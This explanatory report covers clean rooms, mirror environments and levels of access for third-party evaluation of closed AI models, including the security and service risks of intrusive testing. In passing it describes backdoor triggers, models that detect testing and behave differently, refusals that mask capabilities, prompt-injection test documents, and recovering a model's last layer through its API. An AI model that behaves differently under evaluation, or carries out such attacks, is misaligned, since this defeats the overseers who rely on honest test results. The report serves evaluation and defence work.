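# Clean rooms and mirror environments for outside evaluation of AI models

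## Closed models, outside evaluators and separate test environments

In AI evaluation, a clean room is a physically or logically isolated place where outsiders can examine a company's confidential model under rules on what may enter and leave. A mirror environment is a separate copy of the system the company runs for its customers, which outsiders can put under load, attack or strip of its safeguards without affecting the original. Both attract interest because the companies that build the most capable models mostly keep them closed, while governments, customers and insurers want outsiders to check what the models can do.

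### Models and the systems around them

A chatbot's AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to make the output useful. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without safeguards. Developers of closed models therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that takes a prompt (the input text) and returns an answer. Other developers publish their weights, and evaluators can download these open-weight models to examine them.

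Customers can use a closed model only through a production system, which combines the model with its serving software, the developer's standing instructions for every conversation, safety filters on inputs and outputs, and tools such as web search. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for third-party audits of leading developers, lists other parts that can change while the weights stay the same, including memory, rate limits and the rules that route a request to one model or another. A change to any of these parts can alter the system's behaviour. Strong controls may keep a model with worrying abilities from doing much harm, while a model that refuses bad requests in a plain chat may still cause harm when a program lets it chain many tool calls over a long task.

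"Testing the model" can mean two things. Evaluators need the weights without the filters to find out the worst the model could do, but they need the whole production system, in its current configuration, to find out what the public is exposed to.

### Who evaluates from outside

Several kinds of organisation do this work. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) are non-profits. Governments run institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Singapore's AI safety institute. Commercial testers include the security company Irregular, which evaluated the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Regulators mostly read other people's results, though the European Union's AI Office has legal powers to demand access itself.

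Nearly all outside evaluators work remotely and with little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations. A few outsiders, called embedded evaluators, work inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

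### Black, grey and white boxes

Evaluators describe their access in terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, they see only the model's outputs. For example, they can ask the model a secret set of questions about writing malicious software and count the useful answers.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, and the simplest example is the log-probability, the score from which the model picks each next word or piece of a word. Suppose a model would comply with a dangerous request once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who samples 100 answers has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing that happen even once, and would need some 30,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance. With log-probabilities the same evaluator can take a compliant answer, add up the scores along it and get its probability in a single pass. (This covers only the wording tried, and a model can comply in many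 wordings.)

White-box access lets an evaluator see or change every part of a model, including its weights. The evaluator can then guide attacks with gradients, which show what small changes to an input would make a chosen output more likely. They can choose a harmful answer and search for an input that produces it, instead of guessing inputs as a black-box tester must.

The argument that guessing is not good enough goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which says that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and so rely on hunches about which ones matter. The problem is worst for backdoors, which are responses that someone has trained a model to give only after a particular trigger. If the model's vocabulary holds 100,000 word pieces, there are 10²⁵ possible triggers five pieces long, and the model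 looks normal on prompts without the right one. Gradients can guide a search for the trigger, but they don't guarantee that the search will find it.

Outside tests can also miss hidden capabilities because safety training often makes a model refuse a task without removing the underlying skill, and a refusal can look much like inability. Brief retraining on examples of the task (fine-tuning) can bring the skill back. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, may also change how the model behaves and so make a test that looks only at behaviour unreliable.

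Casper and colleagues add that a tester who sees only the combined output of a model and its filters cannot study the filters separately, and so cannot tell whether the model or the filters stopped a bad answer. They also note that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. A sound result therefore requires both deep access for the evaluator and tests kept secret from the developer, though an arrangement can easily provide one without the other.

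Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but the evidence for white-box methods comes largely from open-weight models. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on a closed model by January 2026. The advantage probably carries over, because closed models are the same sort of system, but its size on a leading closed model is not known. Three of the 2024 paper's authors also worked at Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that stands to gain from deeper access.

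"De facto white-box" access, a term used by Casper and colleagues, falls between grey-box and white-box access and is important for clean rooms. It lets the evaluator run any process on the model, including computing gradients and fine-tuning, but not copy the weights. Casper and colleagues also distinguish "outside-the-box" access, which means access to training data, documentation, code and the developer's internal test results.

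Definitions of black-box, grey-box and white-box access vary between papers. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while the 2024 paper reserves fine-tuning for de facto white-box access and above. A model's written-out reasoning is a black-box item in one scheme and a grey-box item in the glossary of Brundage and colleagues. Readers therefore learn little from a report of "grey-box access" unless it also lists the evaluator's permissions.

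### Access levels and assurance levels

Two proposals from January 2026 are meant to fix such lists. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, each combining model access with information and time.

AL1 combines black-box access with limited information. The evaluator can query versions from different points in training, a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse, and the model with its safety filters switched off. The evaluation lasts at least 20 business days, and the authors think this level suits minor updates and low-risk models. AL2 adds grey-box access: log-probabilities, control over sampling, the responses of the safety filters, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. It is meant for releases with a marked increase in capability, and the authors consider it clearly feasible for developers today. AL3 gives white-box access, full internal test reports, details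 of the training data and more than 20 business days. It is meant for cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

The paper matches the three levels to three standards in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. It acknowledges that the code can be read in other ways, and that actual practice inside companies may differ from the public information it relies on.

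Brundage and colleagues ask how far a sceptical third party could rely on an audit's conclusion. Their four AI Assurance Levels cover the whole company as well as the model.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box API to several versions, plus reasoning traces and raw output scores | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
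| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, removal of all safeguards, sample logs, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in unsampled systems; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
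| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques | Possibly late 2027 |

All the dates after the first row depend on investment that the authors were calling for, and many of the authors work at organisations that do audits or want to. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

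The two scales roughly match up to the third step, from black-box to white-box, and differ after that. AAL-4 has no counterpart among the access levels because white-box access is already full access. AAL-4 adds proof that the company has hidden nothing. Concealment is already a concern at AAL-2, where auditors develop statistical signatures of a model to confirm that the one they are testing is the one customers use.

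### Clean rooms, mirrors and enclaves

Clean rooms predate AI audits. In company mergers, a buyer's advisers study the target's secrets in an isolated data room. These advisers, called the "clean team", stay out of decisions in which that knowledge would give an unfair advantage. A clean room is isolated and has rules for what crosses its boundary. Limiting and reviewing everything that leaves is called egress control.

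A mirror environment is a separate copy of the production system, built to be similar enough that tests on the copy show how the live system behaves. The idea is established in the literature, though the term is not. Brundage and colleagues ask for "secure evaluation environments" where auditors can simulate realistic traffic and the developer cannot watch or influence the tests. Mirrors are naturally suited to intrusive tests, which put heavy load on the system, alter it, attack it, or switch off its safeguards or logs, rather than only querying it.

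A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer's hardware whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. An enclave can also produce an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of exactly which software is running inside. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) notes that enclaves still require some trust, because the operator and the chip maker could break the protection by colluding.

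Writers do not always distinguish between these terms. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) uses "secure enclave" for what is clearly a controlled room, with network restrictions and a disabled clipboard. A reader who took the term in its hardware sense would assume the room provides encryption, though none has been promised.

Three related terms cause similar confusion. A software sandbox confines a program so that it cannot affect anything outside its allotted space. In this field, it keeps the model under test from acting on outside systems, whereas a clean room guards confidential material against people. Evaluating a model that can write and run code may well require a sandbox inside a clean room. A staging server is a near-copy of the live system on which a company's own engineers try out changes before release. It can serve as a mirror only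 once somebody has shown that it matches what customers use, and Brundage and colleagues describe relying on an unchecked staging configuration as a typical way for an audit to go wrong. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement, not necessarily involving an isolated computer, in which an authority lets a company try out a product under supervision, for a limited time and on special terms.

### Three test cases

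In the first arrangement, the evaluator uses a public API and the developer switches off logging for the evaluator's account. This is neither a clean room, since the evaluator doesn't enter a controlled environment, nor a mirror, since the questions go to the live system. It protects the weights about as well as ordinary customer access does, but only the developer's promise protects the evaluator's secrets. Trask and colleagues note that the prompts still reach the developer in readable form, and that even a developer who intends to honour the agreement could accidentally include them in later training data. An enclave with attestation would let the evaluator check what the software does with the prompts.

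If a developer gives a government institute a copy of the weights to run on its own computer, the institute has white-box access and the developer sees none of the tests. Whether the computer is a clean room depends on how the institute has isolated it and who controls what leaves, and the developer has to trust the institute's security. The setup is not a mirror, because bare weights lack the filters, instructions and tools of the production system. The institute can learn what the model is capable of but not what a customer would get. Such handovers appear to be rare. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received unprotected frontier weights so that a benchmark could stay secret. They say many evaluators get direct access to weights for other high-stakes tests, which seems to conflict with the statement by Charnock and colleagues that no outsider has piloted white-box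 access on closed models. The likely explanation is that most of those evaluators are employees or effectively employees.

In the last case, the evaluator works on a laptop in the developer's office with a member of staff in the room, which is a clean room in the full sense. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* gives the usual controls: a remote desktop on a separated network, connections only to approved models, no clipboard, external drives or screen capture, and a log of everything the evaluator does. For the most sensitive material, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, it recommends a secure room at the developer's headquarters. These controls protect the developer, but anyone who reads the log can see the evaluator's secret tests. The evaluator may also have no way of telling whether the laptop connects to the live service, a faithful copy or an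 older version.

### What is possible and what is in use

In May 2026 more than a hundred researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They reported a solid academic consensus that deeper access to models allows more scrutiny, and that secure infrastructure can provide that access with limited loss of security. They also reported a gap between the kinds of secure auditing infrastructure that are possible and the kinds in use.

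That agreement is somewhat less independent than the number of participants suggests, because Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore text, was also joint first author of the 2024 paper on black-box audits and a co-author of both January 2026 proposals. Still, staff of several leading developers took part, and they have little obvious reason to overstate how easily outsiders could be given access. The participants left two tasks open: deciding which level of access each kind of evaluation needs, and designing, building and integrating infrastructure that is efficient enough to use.

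## What intrusive tests do to a live service

An evaluator who tests a production system shares it with paying customers. An intrusive test can disturb server capacity, the system's state (its weights, settings and stored data), its safeguards, its logs and user data, and parties outside the company. One test can disturb several of these. For example, sending 30,000 forbidden requests takes up server time, sets off abuse detection and fills the logs with traffic that no customer produced.

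Researchers have reported account suspensions, but the effects on capacity, settings and logs described below are inferred from how shared online services work, not from recorded incidents.

### Capacity

Providers run a popular model on many servers, and each server handles requests from different customers in a batch. At every step, the server reads through the model's weights and adds one word piece to each answer in the batch. Batching saves a great deal of computing, but it makes customers share memory and time. A very long prompt takes up memory that could have held several short conversations, and new requests wait when the batch is full. A tester who sends long prompts can therefore slow down other customers' answers without accessing their data.

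Queueing theory gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. For a single server that can complete μ requests per second and receives λ requests per second, the mean time a request spends in the system, waiting included, is

W = 1/(μ − λ).

Suppose the server can complete one request per second and customers send 0.8 per second, so that it is busy 80 per cent of the time. The mean response time is 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 seconds. If an evaluator adds 0.1 requests per second, traffic grows by an eighth and utilisation rises to 90 per cent, but the mean response time doubles to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 seconds.

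The derivation of the formula starts from the utilisation, ρ = λ/μ. Over a long period, the number of requests in the system rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls from n + 1 to n, so the probability of finding n + 1 requests is ρ times the probability of finding n. The mean number of requests is therefore ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 4 at 80 per cent utilisation and 9 at 90 per cent. By Little's law, which holds for any stable queue, the mean number equals the arrival rate, λ, times the mean time in the system. Dividing ρ/(1 − ρ) by λ gives a mean time of 1/(μ − λ).

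The formula assumes one server that takes one request at a time, customers who arrive independently at a steady average rate and never give up, and service times that follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long). It also assumes the queue has had time to settle. Most of these assumptions don't hold for an AI service. A test script may send thousands of prompts in one burst, which causes longer waits than the formula predicts. If every answer took exactly the same time, the average wait before service would be half as long as predicted. Many providers also cap the number of requests each account can make, so a heavy tester gets error messages before other customers notice anything.

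The number of servers matters most. If 100 identical servers draw on one queue and the other assumptions stay the same, a request waits only when all 100 are busy. The table gives the mean time a request spends in the system as a multiple of the mean service time.

| Utilisation | One server | 100 servers with one queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.02 |
| 95% | 20 | 1.10 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.9 |

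A tester would need to send ten servers' worth of traffic to push the larger service from 80 to 90 per cent of capacity, and customers would still wait only about 2 per cent longer for their answers. A large provider with spare capacity may therefore notice nothing. The risk is greater for a small provider, a new model running on only a few servers, or any provider already close to full capacity at its busiest hour.

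The load also depends on the kind of access. A black-box tester may need 30,000 samples to catch a rare answer. If each sample took 20 seconds of one server's time, the test would occupy that server for a week, or 100 servers for 100 minutes. A tester who can see log-probabilities can avoid most of that sampling, so deeper access can reduce the load on the service.

### Settings, weights and stored data

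Spare capacity doesn't help when a test changes the system itself. Suppose a developer switches off a safety filter so that an evaluator can study the model behind it. Other customers are unaffected if the change applies only to the evaluator's account, but if an engineer applies it to a whole group of servers, every customer whose request goes to that group gets unfiltered responses until somebody notices. Fine-tuning carries a similar risk because it produces a second set of weights, and a mistake in the routing rules can send ordinary users' requests to the fine-tuned model.

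Data left over from a test can keep affecting a live service after the test ends. For example, an evaluator might hide a malicious instruction in a document to see whether a model reading the document obeys it. If the evaluator forgets to remove the document and other users' sessions can reach it, those users remain exposed to the attack.

Engineers can restore the old settings and weights from a backup, but they can't take back answers users have already received. Industry has objected to letting regulators "modify" a live model at all.

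### Abuse detection and suspended accounts

Safety testers ask a model for things its rules forbid, so their prompts look like an attacker's to the provider. An automatic system or a moderator may then suspend the tester's account, which ends the test early and stops all their other work on the same model.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. (Red teaming is testing by people who play the attacker.) They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot tell how many suspensions there were or what prompted them. In the case they do describe, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended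 the artist's account without warning or explanation. Repeated suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

The threat of suspension also affects which tests people run. In informal discussions, the authors and their colleagues described researchers who chose milder attacks or kept to text because images might cause more trouble. Many preferred Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and attack on their own machines. The authors concede that their sample leaves out anyone the risk had deterred entirely. They also do this kind of testing themselves, so they had a stake in the findings. The themes they drew from these discussions all concern obstacles to researchers, and none concerns testers slowing or breaking a service.

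They asked companies for two commitments. One was a "legal safe harbor", a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The promise would cover claims under the US laws against computer intrusion and against bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, and the company would not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. It could not protect anyone from criminal charges, and in some places generating certain images is a crime even for a test.

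A "technical safe harbor" is a company's promise not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to distinguish these researchers from attackers. A university or another independent body could vet researchers beforehand and take responsibility for any misuse under its access keys, as the University of Michigan acted as intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Or the company could run an open appeals process and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended.

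Both commitments protect only researchers who avoid "disrupting systems" and harming other users' experience. They would cover someone who talks a model into giving a forbidden answer, but probably not someone who floods the service with requests to see when it fails.

OpenAI read an early draft and extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the authors still found the scope somewhat unclear. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop also supported safe harbours for outside evaluators, according to the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker. That support is not fully independent, because researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton helped convene the workshop and many of the proposal's authors came from the same universities.

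Exempting an evaluator's account from abuse detection also limits the test. The evaluator can find out what the model and its filters let through, but not whether the provider would have caught and banned a real attacker who sent the same prompts.

### Logs, user data and outsiders

Providers use traffic records to see what customers want and where abuse is growing. Suppose a service normally gets 100 questions a day about a certain weapon, and an evaluator sends 30,000 in one day. Staff may respond to the jump by tightening a filter or looking for an attack that isn't happening. If the provider trains on conversations, test traffic can also end up in the training data, and the next model may do well on the test because it has seen the questions. The provider can label the evaluator's account and exclude its traffic from both analysis and training, but staff can then see which prompts belong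 to the test.

Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret may ask the provider not to log them. Security staff need those logs to spot stolen accounts and reconstruct attacks. If the provider turns off logging for a whole server, it also hides any real attacker there. Turning it off for one account is safer, but anyone who steals the evaluator's password then gets an unwatched account, possibly one without safety filters. A provider could keep the time and size of each request and discard the text. This would still reveal a flood of requests or a login at an odd hour, but not what the intruder asked for.

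Some tests uncover other people's data, for example when a model repeats a stranger's personal details. Longpre and colleagues say the researcher should then stop, report the flaw and delete every copy of the data.

Intrusive tests can also put third parties at risk, though they have no contract with the developer or the evaluator. When a production system can search the web, send messages or run code, a test prompt may cause it to load or attack a third party's website, and a capable model may reach outside companies without being told to. The developer can consent only to tests on its own servers.

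### Industrial control systems

Other industries have long had to decide whether to allow testing on live systems, and two of them have reached opposite answers. In industrial control, which covers the computers that run factories, power grids and pipelines, the usual advice is not to run active scans on working equipment. An active scan sends messages to devices to identify them and find their weaknesses, while a passive scan only listens to existing traffic.

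Much of the advice goes back to three accidents described in *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Two happened during ping sweeps, in which a computer sends a small message to every address on a network to see which ones reply. In the first, a nine-foot robotic arm that had been on standby swung round 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of reach. In the second, a control system in a chip factory froze, which ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. The third was at a gas utility, where consultants testing the office network strayed into a part connected to the pipeline controls. The controls locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

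Duggan says such equipment is fragile because it stays in service so long that its processors are generations out of date, its networks are slow, and its software may contain faults that show up only when an unusual message arrives. He recommends that testers read configuration files, trace cables, listen passively, and scan a duplicate or test system instead of the working one. Operators should know about any test on the site, and where manual control is possible, people who can take over should be present.

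US government bodies, including the departments of energy and homeland security, later issued similar warnings. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, cautions that active scans "may cause device instability". The security vendor runZero quotes this passage critically in its blog post *Operational technology (OT)*. NIST began revising the guide in January 2026, according to Industrial Defender's *NIST Releases Pre-Draft Call for Updates to SP 800-82* (2026).

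These warnings rest on less evidence than their number suggests. Helms, Salazar and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Active Scanning for Energy Delivery Systems*, found that most reports of harm cited the Sandia paper, whose three accidents dated from 1998 and 2004. They then scanned 38 devices in three national laboratories, first with the gentle scans that utilities already used and then with more invasive ones, and compared each device's behaviour before and after. One device developed a problem, which a reboot fixed. Two energy companies told them that they scanned routinely and had seen some trouble, but nothing serious.

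Helms and colleagues conclude that active scanning is unlikely to harm energy systems, but that conclusion seems too strong. One failure in 38 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, and at the observed rate a scan of 400 similar devices would cause about ten to fail. Their own laboratory also developed their main scanning tool and licenses it commercially. The result does show that the danger depends on the device and the scan.

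Unlike a 1990s robot controller, an AI provider's servers receive strange and hostile messages from the public every day. Duggan's argument from fragility is therefore weak for ordinary prompts sent to a chatbot, but stronger for a newly added tool or a model connected to physical equipment. Helms and colleagues' method would transfer easily. A provider could record response times, error rates and refusal rates before an outside test, raise the test's intensity in steps, and see what changed for other customers.

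### Threat-led tests in European finance

Under Article 26 of its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the European Union (2022) requires certain financial firms to carry out threat-led penetration tests at least every three years, though a regulator can change the interval. In these tests, a hired team must attack the live production systems behind the firm's critical functions, using the methods of real criminals or hostile states. FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, explains that only firms selected by the regulator have to take part. These include the largest banks, stock exchanges above a certain size, and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers.

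The method comes from TIBER-EU, a testing framework that the European Central Bank published in May 2018 and updated in January 2025, according to an ECB supervisory guide (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the legal details and explains that a conventional penetration test is not enough because it often examines one system in isolation. A threat-led test is meant to show how the firm's people, procedures and technology hold up together, which a test on a copy of the computers could not do because it would leave out the people.

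The Commission accepts that such a test may crash systems, shut out customers, or lose or expose data. Several safeguards are supposed to keep the risk tolerable.

A small control team inside the firm runs the test without telling the staff who defend its systems. The Commission wants this secrecy because defenders who knew about the test would be more alert than usual. When the defenders notice the intrusion, the control team steps in before their response goes too far. The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) gives the example of a firm that reports the "attack" to law enforcement. Test managers from the responsible authority approve the plan and follow the test throughout.

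Before the attack starts, the control team must assess the risks, and the ECB expects the firm to make sure it can restore the target systems from backups. The Commission counts the defenders' reaction as one of the risks, because they might interrupt a critical service or corrupt data while trying to stop the intruders.

Outside testers normally need insurance, five references and a team with set levels of experience. They are not allowed to destroy equipment without authorisation, make uncontrolled changes, attack systems outside the agreed scope or deliberately interrupt a critical function. The ECB also prohibits blackmail, threats and bribery.

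The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report weekly. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, to help them reach the next stage. The control team can halt the test at any time if it fears damage. Afterwards the testers remove their backdoors and other malware and delete the passwords they captured. The defenders then learn what happened and replay the attack with the testers.

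The Commission gives no figures on how often these tests cause damage. EU lawmakers made the tests compulsory after several years of TIBER-EU, which suggests that they consider the risk manageable.

### Which safeguards suit an AI service

The control team is probably the most useful of these arrangements for an AI developer. A few employees would know which accounts belonged to the evaluator, and everyone else would work as usual. If abuse detection suspended one of those accounts, the control team could record the time and lift the suspension. The evaluator could then finish the test and also find out whether the developer catches attackers, which a blanket exemption wouldn't show.

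Keeping a test secret from other staff is worthwhile only when it measures how they react. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do gains little by surprising the security team, and Duggan's rule that operators should know about the test makes more sense in that case. A bank's control team also reads and approves the full attack plan, but AI evaluators often need to hide their questions from the developer. They could instead disclose the topics, the accounts and the maximum rate of requests.

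A power to halt the test would be easy to adopt, because the extra load ends soon after the evaluator stops sending requests and a developer can reload earlier weights and settings. Cleaning up is harder once test questions have gone into a training run. An insurance requirement would also work for AI evaluators, but few of them could show five earlier engagements of this kind. The Commission lets financial firms hire testers who fall short if the firms take measures against the added risk. AI evaluation would need a similar exception because the field is so young.

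AI evaluations are still short compared with the 12-week minimum, which is about 60 working days. The EU's code of practice gives about 20 working days as the appropriate minimum for most AI evaluations.

Rules about scope are the hardest to transfer to tests of a model that chooses its own actions. A human tester who has signed a contract knows which systems are off limits and can be held to it, but a contract with the evaluator does not bind the model, so only technical barriers can keep the model within the agreed scope.

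Even in finance, testers may not deliberately bring down a critical service or make uncontrolled changes to it. By that standard, an AI evaluator could send hostile prompts to a live service at a moderate rate, with a control team ready to step in. The evaluator would need a separate copy to load the service until it fails, retrain the model, or switch off filters and logs for accounts other than its own.

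## What has to be protected, and from whom

A separate copy of a production system keeps intrusive tests away from customers, but it creates a second set of weights that somebody could steal. Developers and evaluators therefore need to agree on a threat model, a list of what each of them could lose and to whom.

| Asset | Owner | Possible adversaries | How it could be lost or spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
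| Weights | Developer | Foreign states, competitors, criminals, insiders | Copied files, stolen passwords, partial reconstruction from the model's answers |
| Architecture and training methods | Developer | Competitors, foreign states, insiders | Internal documents, an evaluator's notes or memory |
| Unreleased plans | Developer | Competitors, investors, the press | Early sight of a model or its test results |
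| Secret prompts, methods and unpublished findings | Evaluator | The developer, other customers of a shared service, people looking for attack recipes | Server logs, supervising staff, reuse in training |
| Conversations and personal data | Users | Evaluators, other customers, eavesdroppers | Log samples, memorised training data, shared memory on servers |
| Integrity of the result | Everyone who relies on it | The developer or the evaluator | A substituted model, training to the test, invented or omitted findings |

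The developer and the evaluator each own something that needs protection, and each is a possible adversary of the other. A firewall does little to protect them from each other, because each has already given the other access.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) rates threats to remote evaluations on two five-point scales, one for the attacker's resources and one for how far the loss depends on intent. An access key posted online by accident scores lowest on both. A government that breaks into the evaluator's systems through an unknown software flaw scores highest on both. A disgruntled contractor has few resources but a strong motive, and already has inside access. Because of such threats, Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluations, though they expect governments to resist letting foreign evaluators into sensitive sites. Their rankings are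 based on judgement and don't estimate how often each threat occurs.

### What a public interface gives away

An outsider can learn about a model's weights from its answers, without breaking into a server. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered such information from commercial services.

The last step of a language model turns a list of h internal numbers, g, into one score for each of the l word pieces in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying g by a fixed table of weights, W, with l rows and h columns:

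z = Wg.

The number h is the model's width, and it is much smaller than l. Since every list of scores z comes from the same W, all the lists lie in a space of h dimensions. If h were 2, for example, any third list would be a weighted sum of two independent earlier ones, however large the vocabulary. An attacker who collects more than h lists can therefore find the width by counting how many are independent. The same calculation gives W multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix G. The attacker cannot determine G from the scores, because Wg equals (WG)(G⁻¹g) for any G that has an inverse.

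With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues used this method on several of its models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and recovered the whole last layer of both for under $20. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the results, and the researchers deleted the data.

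One layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, an open model on which the authors also tried the method, the last layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 2 per cent of the total. They saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath, where the calculations are no longer simple multiplications.

The attack relied on two interface features, log-probabilities and a setting that lets customers make chosen word pieces more or less likely. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies, also reports that providers restricted these features. Ordinary customers can therefore no longer use the published attack, but an evaluator with grey-box access may get both features back. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne think a legal agreement could deal with that risk (*Ensuring mutual privacy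 is necessary for effective external evaluation*, 2025).

A competitor may not need the weights if it can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models trained this way mostly learn style and little factual knowledge or ability, and they conclude that imitation poses a limited threat to leading models. Developers seem more worried. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) reported this as an allegation. Even if the figures are right, they don't show how much the competitors' models improved.

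Public interfaces have continued to leak information that providers meant to hide. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes recovering hidden reasoning from services run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Users' data can leak too. In one study that Zhou and colleagues review, researchers made ChatGPT repeat its training data at about 150 times the normal rate. Another study examined 17 commercial providers in late 2024 and found that eight stored the processed openings of prompts so they could answer faster when an opening was repeated. Seven of the eight shared this store among customers, so one customer could test guesses about another's prompt by timing the replies. Some of those providers may have changed their systems since. An evaluator on a shared service is also a customer, so secret test prompts could leak in the same way.

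### The RUSI taxonomy

The most systematic attempt to connect evaluators' access with these risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The paper draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual experts. In all, 39 people took part, from leading developers, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity, government and civil society.

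The authors sort the risks into seven categories. Model theft means obtaining a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training process to build something similar. In model manipulation, an adversary changes the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor, whereas a jailbreak bypasses its safeguards without changing the weights. Accidental exposure happens without an adversary. Credential compromise is the theft of an evaluator's login, and access persistence is access that outlives the evaluation. The authors treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as an outcome of the others, but give it its own column in their matrix.

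The paper lists six types of access in its summary and seven in its main text. The matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data.

| Type of access | Theft | Recon-struction | Manip-ulation | Jailbreak | Weapon-isation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
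| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
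| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

"High" means the access is the main mechanism of the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The ratings don't measure how much damage would follow. Queries are rated "high" for jailbreaks because people jailbreak a model by querying it, and any paying customer can already send queries. Reading model internals is rated "high" for theft because it can expose the weights, a loss the developer can't reverse.

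Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals carries the most risk, and the four "high" ratings in that row support this. They rank queries and evaluation data as the least risky. Configuration, meaning access to standing instructions and system settings, arguably belongs with them, since it has no "high" ratings.

For each risk, they list technical, procedural and contractual controls. To protect against theft, they recommend secure enclaves, environments from which nothing can be exported, logging and review of the evaluator's sessions, staff screening, and a contractual duty to destroy data. To protect against stolen logins, they suggest hardware security keys and the narrowest permissions the work allows. Access should expire automatically, with a checklist to confirm that it has. The developer is responsible for every technical control and shares responsibility for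 nearly everything else.

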